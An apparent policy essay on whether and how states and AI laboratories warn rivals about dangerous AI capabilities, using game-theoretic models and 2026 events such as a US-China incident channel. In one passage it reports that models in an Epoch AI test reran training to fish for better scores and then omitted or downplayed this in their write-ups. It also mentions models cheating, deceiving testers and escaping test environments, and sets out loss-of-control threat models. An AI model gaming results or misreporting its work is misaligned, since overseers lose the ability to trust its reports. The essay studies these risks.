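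In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research that runs without humans. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. They don't assume that progress would speed up in proportion, but even a tenfold speedup would fit ten years of AI development into one. If that speedup lasted, a state that started the recursion six months before its rival would make about five years of progress before the rival could begin.

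The same speed leaves people less time to check the work. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one arrives. At ten times the speed, a generation that would have lasted a year lasts about five weeks. Automated researchers could do safety work too, but a company in a race has a reason to assign most of them to making the next model stronger. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, companies also have a strong incentive to remove humans from the process, because the first to automate stands to gain a decisive advantage.

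Hendrycks and colleagues add that nobody can rehearse the later stages at full scale without risking disaster. In their judgement, losing control is "highly likely and the default" if people start the process at full speed, even with the best existing safeguards. A slower process with people checking each step might be much safer, but it would also produce a smaller lead.

News that a rival has automated its AI research therefore raises both v, the value of catching up, and h, the extra risk of rushing, in Ding's equation. Suppose v_H is 100 instead of 10 and h is 65 instead of 3, with the cost of accelerating still at 3. A receiver that is 70% sure of the sender's progress expects a payoff of 70 − 3 − 65 = +2 from accelerating, so it speeds up. If it puts h at 70, the expected payoff is −3 and it keeps to its schedule. Two officials whose estimates of the danger differ by less than a tenth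 would give opposite advice, and the sender has no good way of knowing whose advice the receiver will follow.

### Sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a threatened state to try to stop the sender's project instead of speeding up its own. The receiver is in danger from the system if the sender loses control of it, and from the sender if the sender keeps control and the system is powerful enough. Either danger is a reason to try to stop the project, so it hardly matters which half of a mixed warning the receiver believes.

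Hendrycks and colleagues list the ways a state could attack a rival's AI project, from least to most severe. Spies would start by reading the developer's messages. At most companies, they would need only one flaw in Slack or the iPhone that its maker didn't know about. Saboteurs could then secretly spoil training runs or make chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then physical attacks, then threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of such attacks would usually be enough to deter rivals, which is the idea behind MAIM, their proposed deterrence regime. They also think this threat would give states the leverage to demand inspections of each other's projects.

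"Superintelligence Strategy" doubts that rivals would all honor a voluntary pause that begins when a test finds a hazardous capability, because "militaries desire precisely these hazardous capabilities." This is a good objection for hacking and automated research, but it is weaker for deception, since no army wants a model that lies to its own operators.

The historical record on preventive attacks is mixed. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, but it never attacked, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The Stuxnet worm, however, damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. China's known responses to Mythos in 2026 were mostly products and speeches. This is limited evidence about whether rivals would resort to sabotage, because any sabotage would be secret and Mythos was not a bid for dominance through automated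 research.

Sabotage may also work badly against this ability. As *Against racing to AGI* points out, AI progress comes partly from better algorithms and chips, which don't depend on any one data centre, so attacks would probably delay the work without ending it. An advanced project could also use its AI systems to fix its own security flaws. If hackers could no longer get in, rivals could only threaten missile strikes, and a state's mistaken belief about what its rival was training could start a war.

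Such mistakes seem quite likely. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments could easily disagree about which of them is stronger. If a notice disclosed only that a threshold had been crossed, the receiver would have to guess how far the sender had gone, perhaps during a crisis.

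### A race that defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from similar fears and argue for restraint. They dispute the argument that the United States should race to build superintelligence. That argument assumes that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and ask what else follows from them.

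A rational rival would see the American project as a threat to its survival. If the rival could steal the research, the United States would gain no lead. If it couldn't, it would have a reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three exceptions: the rival doesn't realise what is at stake, it doesn't know how far the project has got, or it thinks it can win. A rival that has received a capability notice knows too much for the first two to apply. The third requires a very close race, in which nobody has time for safety.

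Their second argument concerns speed. Gradual improvement would give rivals time to catch up or interfere, so a decisive advantage probably requires extremely rapid improvement, perhaps through automated research. But methods of control are most likely to fail during rapid improvement, so a state would be least likely to keep control of the system when it had the most to gain from it. Katzke and Futerman also warn that a race to protect democracy might end it, because even if the state did keep control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions.

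None of this would influence a government that rejected the assumptions. Officials who expected automated research to bring useful but gradual improvement would see neither a decisive advantage nor an extreme danger in it, and would probably just adopt it.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which the United States cares only about its own survival and still builds superintelligence. It believes that building carries a 10% risk of losing control, but that if it doesn't build, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad. A Chinese notice of automated research would presumably raise the 20% estimate. Holding back makes sense to such a state only if it expects its rival to hold back too. Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side would most like both to hold back but would rather race than hold back alone.

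### The disputed payoffs

*Against racing to AGI* starts with the case for racing, changes its payoffs one at a time, and reaches the same kind of dilemma. The numbers are what one state gets in each outcome.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than its supporters think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
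| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. The second row adds the dangers of a race, which include AI takeover, misuse and preventive war. These dangers make mutual racing worth less, but not by enough to change either state's decision, because racing is still the better choice in both cases.

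The reward for racing alone is smaller in the third row. A leader might need to be many generations ahead to dominate, and rivals could steal its models before then. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, might not help the leader either, because it adds to the risk of losing control. Racing alone is now worth the same as mutual restraint, but racing is still better if the rival races, so a nervous government might race anyway. A state does better by holding back only in the last row, where cooperation also reduces the risk of catastrophe and war, and only if its rival does the same.

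If the state expects its rival to hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 5p and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above one third. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers (10, 2, 1 and 0, in the same order), p only has to be above one ninth. *Against racing to AGI* uses its numbers only to rank the outcomes, so these fractions are illustrations, but they show how much the choice depends on trust.

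A warning about automated research could change two numbers in the last row. If the prize looks more real, the receiver might raise its value for racing alone to 4, and it would then need to be 50% sure of its rival's restraint before holding back. If instead the danger looks more real, the receiver might lower its value for mutual racing to 0.5, and it would need to be only 20% sure. If both numbers change, the two effects cancel out and the receiver needs to be one-third sure, as before.

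But the warning probably also lowers p, because a state that has just automated its AI research doesn't look like it is holding back. This drop alone could start a race. Evidence that the sender had stopped at the threshold would raise p.

If a race between two states were worse for each than being dominated by the other, because it might end in human extinction, a state should hold back even if its rival raced. It would then not need to trust its rival to hold back too. *Against racing to AGI* mentions this possibility but leaves it out of its numbers, and it takes no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

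The three accounts differ on how a government would respond to learning that its rival has automated AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues would expect it to spy on the project and threaten to disable it. Katzke and Futerman would expect a rational government to seek a verifiable agreement, but to steal the work or attack if the rival carried on. *Against racing to AGI* argues that the government would do best to pursue cooperation, perhaps backed by deterrence, instead of joining the race. This is more advice than prediction, and a government could ignore it. Rendall and colleagues think there is still time to take it, since China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

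### Knowing when it has happened

Before any of this can begin, somebody has to decide that a state has automated its AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that shows how hard this is to judge.

Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours each of computing time on AI chips, with no internet access. Each had to invent a post-training technique that beat a strong existing method. Post-training is the stage of training that refines a model's behaviour and skills. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human technique that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes.

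OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, while the technique from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did not improve performance. Sol's score allows for the fact that its method made training much slower. Without that adjustment, it would have been 35%. The result for one model on one task can therefore more than double depending on how the tester scores it.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A government that relied on such write-ups would think the threshold was closer than it was. Its test of research ability would also have produced evidence of deception.

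Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human technique during training, but they still fell short of it. Owen and Bye suggest that AI has trouble both finding research ideas and carrying them out. The test covered only one innovation, though, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

Other evidence from 2026 makes automation look much closer. Sol, the model that scored 15%, post-trained the smaller Luna model on its own from a fairly vague prompt, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Anthropic estimated that humans made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its research, but stressed that Claude could not yet design its own successor without help. In May, Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) said AI could already automate a major component of AI research.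 It cited measurements showing that the longest tasks AI can complete about half the time had grown from around 30 seconds of human work in 2022 to 12 hours.

These findings are compatible if AI is much better at applying known methods than at inventing new ones. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes the related point that benchmarks, unlike a lot of research, mostly cover narrow tasks with answers anyone can check.

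Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far AI has automated it. No score is an obvious point at which a government should notify its rivals. Developers have to pick their own thresholds. Google DeepMind has one for automating AI research and another for accelerating it, and its documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached, according to FutureSearch. A rival government with a lower threshold could conclude that the same model had reached it.

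Giving notice too early or too late would be harmful. Early notice may start a race over an ability that nobody has. If the sender waits for certainty and research is running at ten times the normal speed, every three months of delay adds two and a half years of progress to its lead.

### How evidence of danger reveals ability

Automated research is obviously both a danger and an advantage. A warning that seems to be purely about danger can also be news of an advantage, because dangerous results tend to come from capable models. As early as 2023, Shevlane and colleagues explained that more capable models are good at a wider range of tasks, which gives them more ways to cause harm, and that the worst scenarios combine several skills. A model that can find software flaws, plan over long periods and mislead its supervisors is dangerous because it combines these skills, most of which a rival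 would find useful.

Deception takes skill. According to Shevlane and colleagues, a deceptive model has to construct believable lies, predict their effect on a person and keep track of what it must conceal. These skills would also be useful to an intelligence officer.

A receiver could use news of deception to estimate how advanced the sender is. Suppose the receiver starts out 30% confident that the sender has an advanced model. It thinks an advanced model would deceive its testers 60% of the time, and an ordinary model 10% of the time. After a notice of deception, its confidence should rise to 72%, which is above the 60% at which the laboratory in Ding's example starts to rush. The notice might still discourage racing if it also raised h to 6, since the threshold would then be 90%.

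A notice about a model's deception can cover only the lies that somebody caught, and a clumsy lie is poor evidence of ability. If the model fooled experts for months, the receiving state learns much more about the model's strength. It also learns more about the danger, so the sender can't easily report one without revealing the other.

A model's ability is different from its inclination to misbehave, however. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reported that OpenAI announced the record while acknowledging in the model's documentation that the model sometimes cheated. Similarly, *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* concerns a contest to train a small image-recognition system as fast as possible. According to its title, Fable led both at the task and at exploiting loopholes in the instructions. But in Gray Swan's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the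 strongest models, cheated least. A report that a model cheats therefore reveals little about its ability unless the cheating was hard.

Even governments that already cooperate have trouble separating information about shared dangers from information that gives a strategic advantage. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) examined what the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, should tell their counterparts abroad. Research that makes a model safer often makes it more reliable, and therefore more useful. The methods testers need to draw out a model's dangerous abilities could also help someone misuse it. Leaked test results might alert a competitor to a line of research it had not thought promising.

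Thurnherr sorts information into three tiers. The first, which institutes should share by default, includes testing standards and definitions of an AI incident. The second, which they should decide on case by case, includes detailed test methods and results from models already in use. The third, which they should withhold or share only with trusted allies, includes secret technical details and results of tests on unreleased models.

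The hypothetical notice about a model that deceived its testers would fall in the third tier, because the model was still being tested. The notice would warn of a danger that every developer might share, but its timing would also reveal what the sender was about to release. The institutes could share a general test for deception much more freely than the result that showed why the test was needed.

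### Five crossings compared

Assistance with biological weapons is another difficult case. A state could want this ability for a weapons programme, but developing it would give the state little protection. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have a large advantage, because a pathogen spreads by itself while a cure takes a long time to develop. They also think that even rival states share an interest in keeping the ability from terrorists. A warning about it is therefore mainly hazard-revealing for a government that doesn't want such weapons. Defenders can restrict access to models and screen orders for synthetic DNA, though neither would stop an outbreak that had already begun.

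Whether a rival could copy automated research is harder to judge. The goal is no secret. In August 2026 a Chinese company and Tsinghua University released an open model designed to improve AI, according to Sina's *谷歌Jeff Dean离职创业押注AI自动研究，清华系团队开源35B AI4AI模型* (2026). The model has 35 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but its release doesn't show that the team could match the leading American companies. A state could also steal the technology. *Against racing to AGI* puts AI companies at about level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where only level 5 would keep out a determined major power.

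The table gives a rough answer for a typical case of each crossing.

| Crossing | Who is harmed | Does building it protect the builder? | Can a rival copy it? | Can defenders act on the notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception of developers | The developer first, then its users | No | It may appear in the rival's models without anyone wanting it | Yes, if they have models capable enough to test |
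| Loss of control | The developer first, then possibly everyone | No | Nobody would want to, but similar systems may fail in the same way | Partly, by improving containment and monitoring |
| Cyber offence | Anyone with unrepaired systems | Partly, because it finds the builder's own flaws | Yes, probably within months | Yes, though old infrastructure is slow to repair |
| Biological weapons assistance | Potentially everyone, including the builder's own people | Very little | Yes, and small groups may be able to as well | Partly, through screening and limits on access |
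| AI research automation | Rivals if control holds, everyone if it fails | Against a rival's lead, but not against loss of control | Probably, by research or theft, unless the leader pulls away too fast | Very little, except by changing their own plans or bargaining |

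## Why states and developers withhold warnings

A laboratory or government that discovers an AI system has crossed a dangerous capability threshold can keep quiet about it. In Ding's model, a laboratory that warns gets defenders to act, which lowers the chance of an accident that would harm the laboratory. But preparing the warning takes resources, for example to have outsiders validate the finding or to remove details that an attacker could use. The laboratory also loses if its rival responds by speeding up AI development.

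This last loss is larger for a laboratory with a valuable lead that the rival could still close. In Ding's example, a laboratory with an advanced project loses 3 if the rival speeds up, and one with a less advanced project loses 1. The laboratories whose warnings would reveal the most progress therefore have the most reason to withhold them.

### How often laboratories warn and rivals react

In the example, the cost of preparing a warning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. Let b be the laboratory's return from warning, including any outside reward, and let x be the fraction of warnings after which the rival speeds up. Among laboratories that have found something dangerous, the shares that report it are

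advanced laboratories: (b − 3x) / 12

other laboratories: (b − x) / 12

As before, the rival speeds up only if it is at least 60% sure that the sender is advanced.

If b is 4 and the rival never reacts, a third of advanced laboratories and a third of the others would report. Since 70% of dangerous findings come from advanced laboratories, the rival would be 70% sure that any report came from an advanced one, and it should react every time. But if it did, only 8% of advanced laboratories would report, compared with 25% of the others. The rival would then be only 44% sure, and it should stay on schedule.

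Neither pattern is stable, so the outcome is in between. The rival speeds up after 60.61% of warnings, while 18.18% of advanced laboratories and 28.28% of the others report. At these rates, a warning leaves the rival exactly 60% sure that the laboratory is advanced, which makes it indifferent between speeding up and not. Given the same evidence, a laboratory whose warning would cost 3 to prepare reports only if it is less advanced. Real governments don't choose at random, so the 60.61% is easier to understand as the sender's uncertainty about how much speeding up would cost its rival.

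If a law forced every laboratory to publish its dangerous findings, the rival would again be 70% sure after each report, and it would always speed up. This result holds only if the average finding is strong enough evidence of progress. If only half of dangerous findings came from advanced laboratories, neither compulsory nor voluntary reports would make the rival speed up. Ding also points out that a compulsory rule might change which tests companies run, and a company that has to publish whatever it finds may search less thoroughly.

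Compulsory publication isn't necessarily safer, either. In the example, defenders who receive a warning reduce the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points, while a rival that speeds up in response increases it by 4. Warnings therefore reduce the risk only if the rival reacts to fewer than 75% of them. Voluntary warnings at a return of 4 lower the overall accident probability by 0.0244 percentage points. The effect is small because only about 4% of all projects issue a warning. By the same calculation, publishing every dangerous finding would raise the overall probability by 0.2 percentage points.

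### Why rewards help only up to a limit

A government that wants more warnings could reward them with money, legal protection or good publicity. Ding's equations give these results for different returns:

| Return from warning (b) | Advanced laboratories that report | Other laboratories that report | Warnings followed by pursuit | Change in accident probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
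| 0.75, with no outside reward | 3.41% | 5.30% | 11.36% | −0.0202 |
| 2.475, the safest level | 11.25% | 17.50% | 37.50% | −0.0394 |
| 4 | 18.18% | 28.28% | 60.61% | −0.0244 |
| 7 | 33.33% | 50.00% | 100% | +0.0767 |

A larger reward persuades more laboratories to report, including advanced ones that had kept quiet. If the rival's behaviour stayed the same, each warning would be better evidence of progress, so the rival reacts more often and some of the advanced laboratories stop reporting again. Up to a reward of 2.475, the benefit of extra warnings outweighs the harm from the rival's extra pursuit. At 4.95 the whole benefit is gone, and at 6.6 or more the rival always reacts.

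The damage would be hard to notice because, for any reward below 6.6, a warning still makes the rival exactly 60% sure that the sender is advanced. An official who checked whether the reporting laboratories had become more advanced would find no change, even though rivals were rushing more often.

A reward helps in this example because the sender would lose only 25 in an accident while its rival would lose 100, so the sender ignores most of the harm and warns too rarely. If the sender stood to lose 140 or more in an accident, and its purely competitive losses stayed the same, any reward would increase the risk.

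Without a reward, it is also possible that nobody warns. If the rival took any warning as proof of an advanced project, it would always speed up, and a return of 0.75 wouldn't cover even a less advanced laboratory's loss. Ding argues that this silence is fragile, because less advanced laboratories have more to gain from warning and a reasonable rival would realise that.

### A confidential channel to defenders

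Ding then adds a confidential channel, which lets the laboratory warn defenders without its rival finding out. This channel reaches fewer defenders, so a report lowers the accident probability by 2 points instead of 3, and the laboratory's return is 3.75 instead of 4. An advanced laboratory that uses the channel gives up 0.25 but avoids the risk of losing 3 to pursuit.

An advanced laboratory does equally well by warning in public or reporting confidentially if the rival reacts to 0.25/3, or 8.33%, of public warnings. If the rival reacted more often, every advanced laboratory would report confidentially, and the rival would gain nothing by rushing in response to public warnings, since only less advanced laboratories would still issue them. If it reacted less often, every advanced laboratory would warn in public, and the rival would have good reason to rush.

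The rate of pursuit per public warning therefore falls from 60.61% to 8.33%. The share of laboratories that report rises to 31.25% among advanced laboratories and 32.64% among others. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report use the confidential channel. The reduction in accident probability grows more than sixfold, from 0.0244 to 0.1593 points.

This result assumes above all that the channel doesn't leak. In the example, only advanced laboratories use it, so a rival that learned of a confidential report would know that the sender was advanced. Ding doesn't model leaks, but in the same equations each percentage point of leak risk adds a percentage point to pursuit after public warnings, because a leakier channel protects advanced laboratories less. A 10% risk of a leak would raise pursuit to about 18%. If the risk were a little over 50%, laboratories would stop using the channel.

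The example also assumes that the outside reward is the same for both channels and that a rival can't infer from defenders' actions that they received a report. A sudden wave of repairs might reveal the report. But American companies' reports to their government about weaknesses in cryptography reportedly stayed secret for months in 2026, so a small channel can keep reports secret for a while.

Confidentiality is less useful for warnings about deception by AI models, because everyone developing similar models needs them, including developers who work for the rival. A sender can tell Microsoft about a flaw in Windows without telling Beijing, but it can't warn all of these developers without telling Chinese laboratories.

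### Which crossings a laboratory would hide

The earlier values of h, the extra risk of rushing, can go into Ding's equations, although Ding doesn't compare different kinds of danger. Suppose the return from warning is 4 and only h changes. If h is 6, as for a serious loss-of-control danger, the rival would rush only if it were 90% sure of the sender's progress. A warning never makes it that sure, so it doesn't react, and a third of advanced laboratories report. If h is −2, as for an ability that helps its owner defend itself, the rival always reacts and only 8% of advanced laboratories report.

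Laboratories should therefore be most open about deception and loss of control, more secretive about cyber attack, and most secretive about automated research, because a lead there would be worth far more than 3. But a laboratory might be happy to announce a lead so large that rivals would give up.

Companies also have reasons to stay silent that are unrelated to rivals. A company that admits its model deceived its testers may lose customers or draw scrutiny from regulators. Fear of these consequences could lead it to withhold a finding that reveals a hazard, even if every competitor would respond by slowing down.

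### Secrets kept in the same place

Governments may also withhold a warning because it would reveal other information. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that under an agreement to limit weapons, a state must reveal enough to convince its rival that it is complying, but not so much that the rival could use the information to attack it or arm against it. Sometimes no level of openness meets both requirements. They count voluntary reports as a form of openness, alongside inspections and overflights, because a rival may draw conclusions the sender did not intend.

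The main example is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted access to palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to get him overthrown at the time, and the CIA had agents in the inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he still had weapons, and this belief contributed to the invasion of 2003.

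Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed how weak it was. The Admiralty wrote in 1932 that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only while other countries didn't know. In Ding's model, by contrast, the laboratories that are ahead have the most to hide. A rival therefore can't easily tell whether silence hides a lead or a weakness.

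Coe and Vaynman's argument is about arms control, so applying it to AI warnings takes some guesswork. It suggests that a dangerous capability is more likely to stay secret if other secrets are "colocated" with it, so that disclosing the capability could expose them too. A company that finds deception in a commercial model can describe the test without revealing much else. If the same behavior appeared in a model running on a military network, a useful warning might reveal what the network was for and how to disrupt it. A government would probably hide that failure, even though the news would make its rival more careful.

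By this reasoning, governments would also hide proof that a model can carry out cyber-attacks or automate research, because they could hardly show either without revealing software flaws, computing power or training methods. Whether they hid a model's ability to help with biological weapons would depend on where the model was tested, and a state with a secret weapons programme would have the most to hide.

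States have occasionally found ways to verify compliance without exposing other secrets. A treaty of the late 1980s banned land-based intermediate-range missiles. To check compliance, American inspectors used a sensor at a Soviet factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of the other missiles made there. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a third party that sees everything and reports only whether a state is complying. But both sides would have to trust the third party not to leak, and the experience of weapons inspections in Iraq makes that trust hard to establish.

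### Abilities that work only while they are secret

Some military abilities lose their value once the target knows about them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives an example from the 1960s, when the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. It kept this secret because it feared that the Soviets would make their submarines quieter. They did so after a spy ring revealed the tracking, and the United States needed years to recover even part of the ability.

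A hidden ability can't deter anyone, however, so a state sometimes gains by revealing it. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, argue that this happens more often in long peacetime competition than earlier scholars thought. A state is more likely to hide an ability if it couldn't replace it and its adversary could easily counter it. According to East German intelligence, the United States had such an ability in the early 1980s, a programme called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet command systems, and never hinted at it to Moscow.

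The United States made the opposite choice in 1983. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, it released its recordings of Soviet air-defence communications to show that Moscow was lying. The ability to intercept these communications was useful but hardly unique, and changing their procedures would have been slow and expensive for the Soviets.

Applied to AI, these criteria suggest that states would readily reveal a general ability to find software flaws, since a rival can't repair every flaw at once. They would hide particular flaws, because each becomes useless once a rival repairs it, though a state whose model finds thousands would lose less by revealing a few. That state would have more reason to hide a method of breaking a widely used encryption algorithm, because the method would be hard to replace. Automated research looks like the strongest case for secrecy, since the state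 would have no substitute for it and a rival could respond with theft or sabotage.

Green and Long's argument applies poorly to AI deception and loss of control, because these have no military value for a government to protect. A government might still hide such a problem if an enemy could exploit it.

A state can reveal that it has an ability while hiding the technical details, as Holmes (2020) points out in *Article Review 145*, a reply to Green and Long's article. The December 2026 cryptography announcement did roughly this, though mainly to get defenders to change their encryption rather than to deter rivals. Green and Long focus mostly on whether an adversary could counter an ability, whereas Ding considers a rival that wants to copy it. A state that revealed a tool because nobody could defend against it might give its rivals a strong reason to build one.

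A state may stay silent unintentionally, because the person responsible for warning a rival might not know there is anything to report. The Pentagon restricts its most sensitive programmes to small groups, and Green and Long write that even officials who can see all the department's programmes may not have access to those of the intelligence agencies.

### What Flyorov learned from missing papers

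In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics. He concluded, correctly, that the United States had a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. David Holloway tells the story in *Stalin and the Bomb*.

American physicists had created this silence themselves. According to Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried to organise it in 1939, but the plan failed when a French team insisted on publishing. In June 1940, with the German army overrunning France, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee was withholding the sensitive ones, without government involvement.

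The secrecy protected very useful results, including a paper predicting the element later called plutonium and a measurement showing that carbon absorbs few enough neutrons to be suitable for a nuclear reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. In Bostrom's terms, the physicists prevented a data hazard but created a signaling hazard, because their silence revealed that they had something to hide. TIME even reported that American scientific publications were under voluntary censorship and that *The Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one.

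His inference from the silence probably had little effect on Soviet policy. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. Soviet spies had meanwhile obtained a British report that a bomb was feasible. According to the review, this and news of a German project made Stalin think seriously about resuming the research, but progress was still slow. In July 1945, President Truman told Stalin about the successful American test, though Stalin may not have taken it in. The Soviet crash programme began after the bombing of Hiroshima.

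Silence is usually much weaker evidence than it was for Flyorov. In Ding's example, with a return of 4, the rival thinks there is a 22% chance that the other laboratory is advanced, and hearing nothing lowers this only to about 20%. Most silent laboratories have nothing to report, but some are hiding something. Flyorov could conclude more because a whole field that had published regularly had stopped. A rival might draw a similar conclusion if a company that had always published its models' hacking scores left them out.

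### Reporting dangers and never advantages

A state can report every case of deception or loss of control but never report an ability that a rival would want. If it follows this policy from the beginning, a rival learns nothing from its silence about cyber abilities, because it would be silent whether or not it had any. A state that sometimes announces such abilities gives rivals more reason to wonder when it doesn't. If a state adopts the policy only after years of publishing test results, the sudden silence can alert rivals that it has something to hide, which was the mistake physicists made when they stopped publishing fission research in 1940.

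The reports of danger would still reveal something about the advantages they left out. Suppose a rival receives four notices of deception in a year, each about a different model, and believes that half of the models capable of such deception can also break into well-defended networks. It would expect two of the four to have that ability, even though the sender hadn't mentioned it. That estimate might be far too high, and the sender couldn't correct it without breaking its policy. As the Iraqi case shows, a government that suspects the worst may treat missing information as confirmation.

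The rival would also notice that every message gave it a reason to slow down, and it might discount them as it would any selective evidence. States choose disclosures for their effect. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes revealing a capability to make competitors spend money defending against something they only partly understand.

Warnings that reveal both a shared danger and a strategic advantage would be the hardest to edit. If a model escaped its test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, the sender could report the escape and leave out the flaw to keep the advantage of knowing about it. But any competent reader would ask how the model got out, and a notice that explained everything else would suggest that it had used an undisclosed flaw.

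## What existing and proposed notification rules cover

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, but neither has publicly agreed to report what its models can do. Most proposed rules also cover only incidents, so a state could follow them without ever reporting what its models can do. Incident notices would still contain some news of strategic advantage.

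### The U.S.-China channel

On 20 September 2026, after talks in New York with China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Lim and Kok (2026) noted in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that he didn't explain how it would work. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip export controls. Leaving them out probably helped, because about a week earlier Anthropic's chief executive had combined a warning about AI with a request to keep restricting chip sales to China, and Beijing had attacked his motives.

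The officials in New York also discussed early warnings of potential threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Such threats could include capabilities that haven't hurt anyone yet, so a channel that covered them might have carried capability notices.

The United States and China announced a narrower measure. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), released late on 25 September, the White House promised a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. China's State Council used nearly the same sentence, with "AI" in place of "SI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each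 side would tell the other.

It is also unclear whether the channel covers military systems. At the same summit the two sides agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If an AI system on a warship malfunctioned, officials might use either the AI channel or the military one.

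In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a direct channel through which either nation could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Each government would therefore report trouble with its own country's systems. This arrangement suits loss of control, where the developer usually knows first, but works poorly for cyber attacks, since a government that attacked its rival on purpose would be very unlikely to report it.

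Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This is the part of the American plan closest to sharing news of capabilities, but it covers how to run tests, not their results. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

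Chinese accounts give less detail. Shi and Liu's (2026) Xinhua report on the same speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, mentioned the dialogue and the shared risks but not the alert channel. China Daily named AI in its headline about the New York talks, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), but Xinhua's account gave no specifics about what the two sides had discussed. The omissions may not mean much, because the State Council had already announced the channel.

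Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the mechanism requires only that both sides acknowledge shared vulnerabilities, not that they have strategic trust. It could help the two governments establish facts and intentions early in a crisis if they agreed on contacts, incident categories and emergency procedures. Sun's main concern is miscalculation. A channel could prevent miscalculation without making a rival more careful about its own models.

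A week after Bessent's speech, the public still didn't know who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The same article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical failure as an attack.

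After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that week, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That rule covers the use of AI and wouldn't require either government to report anything.

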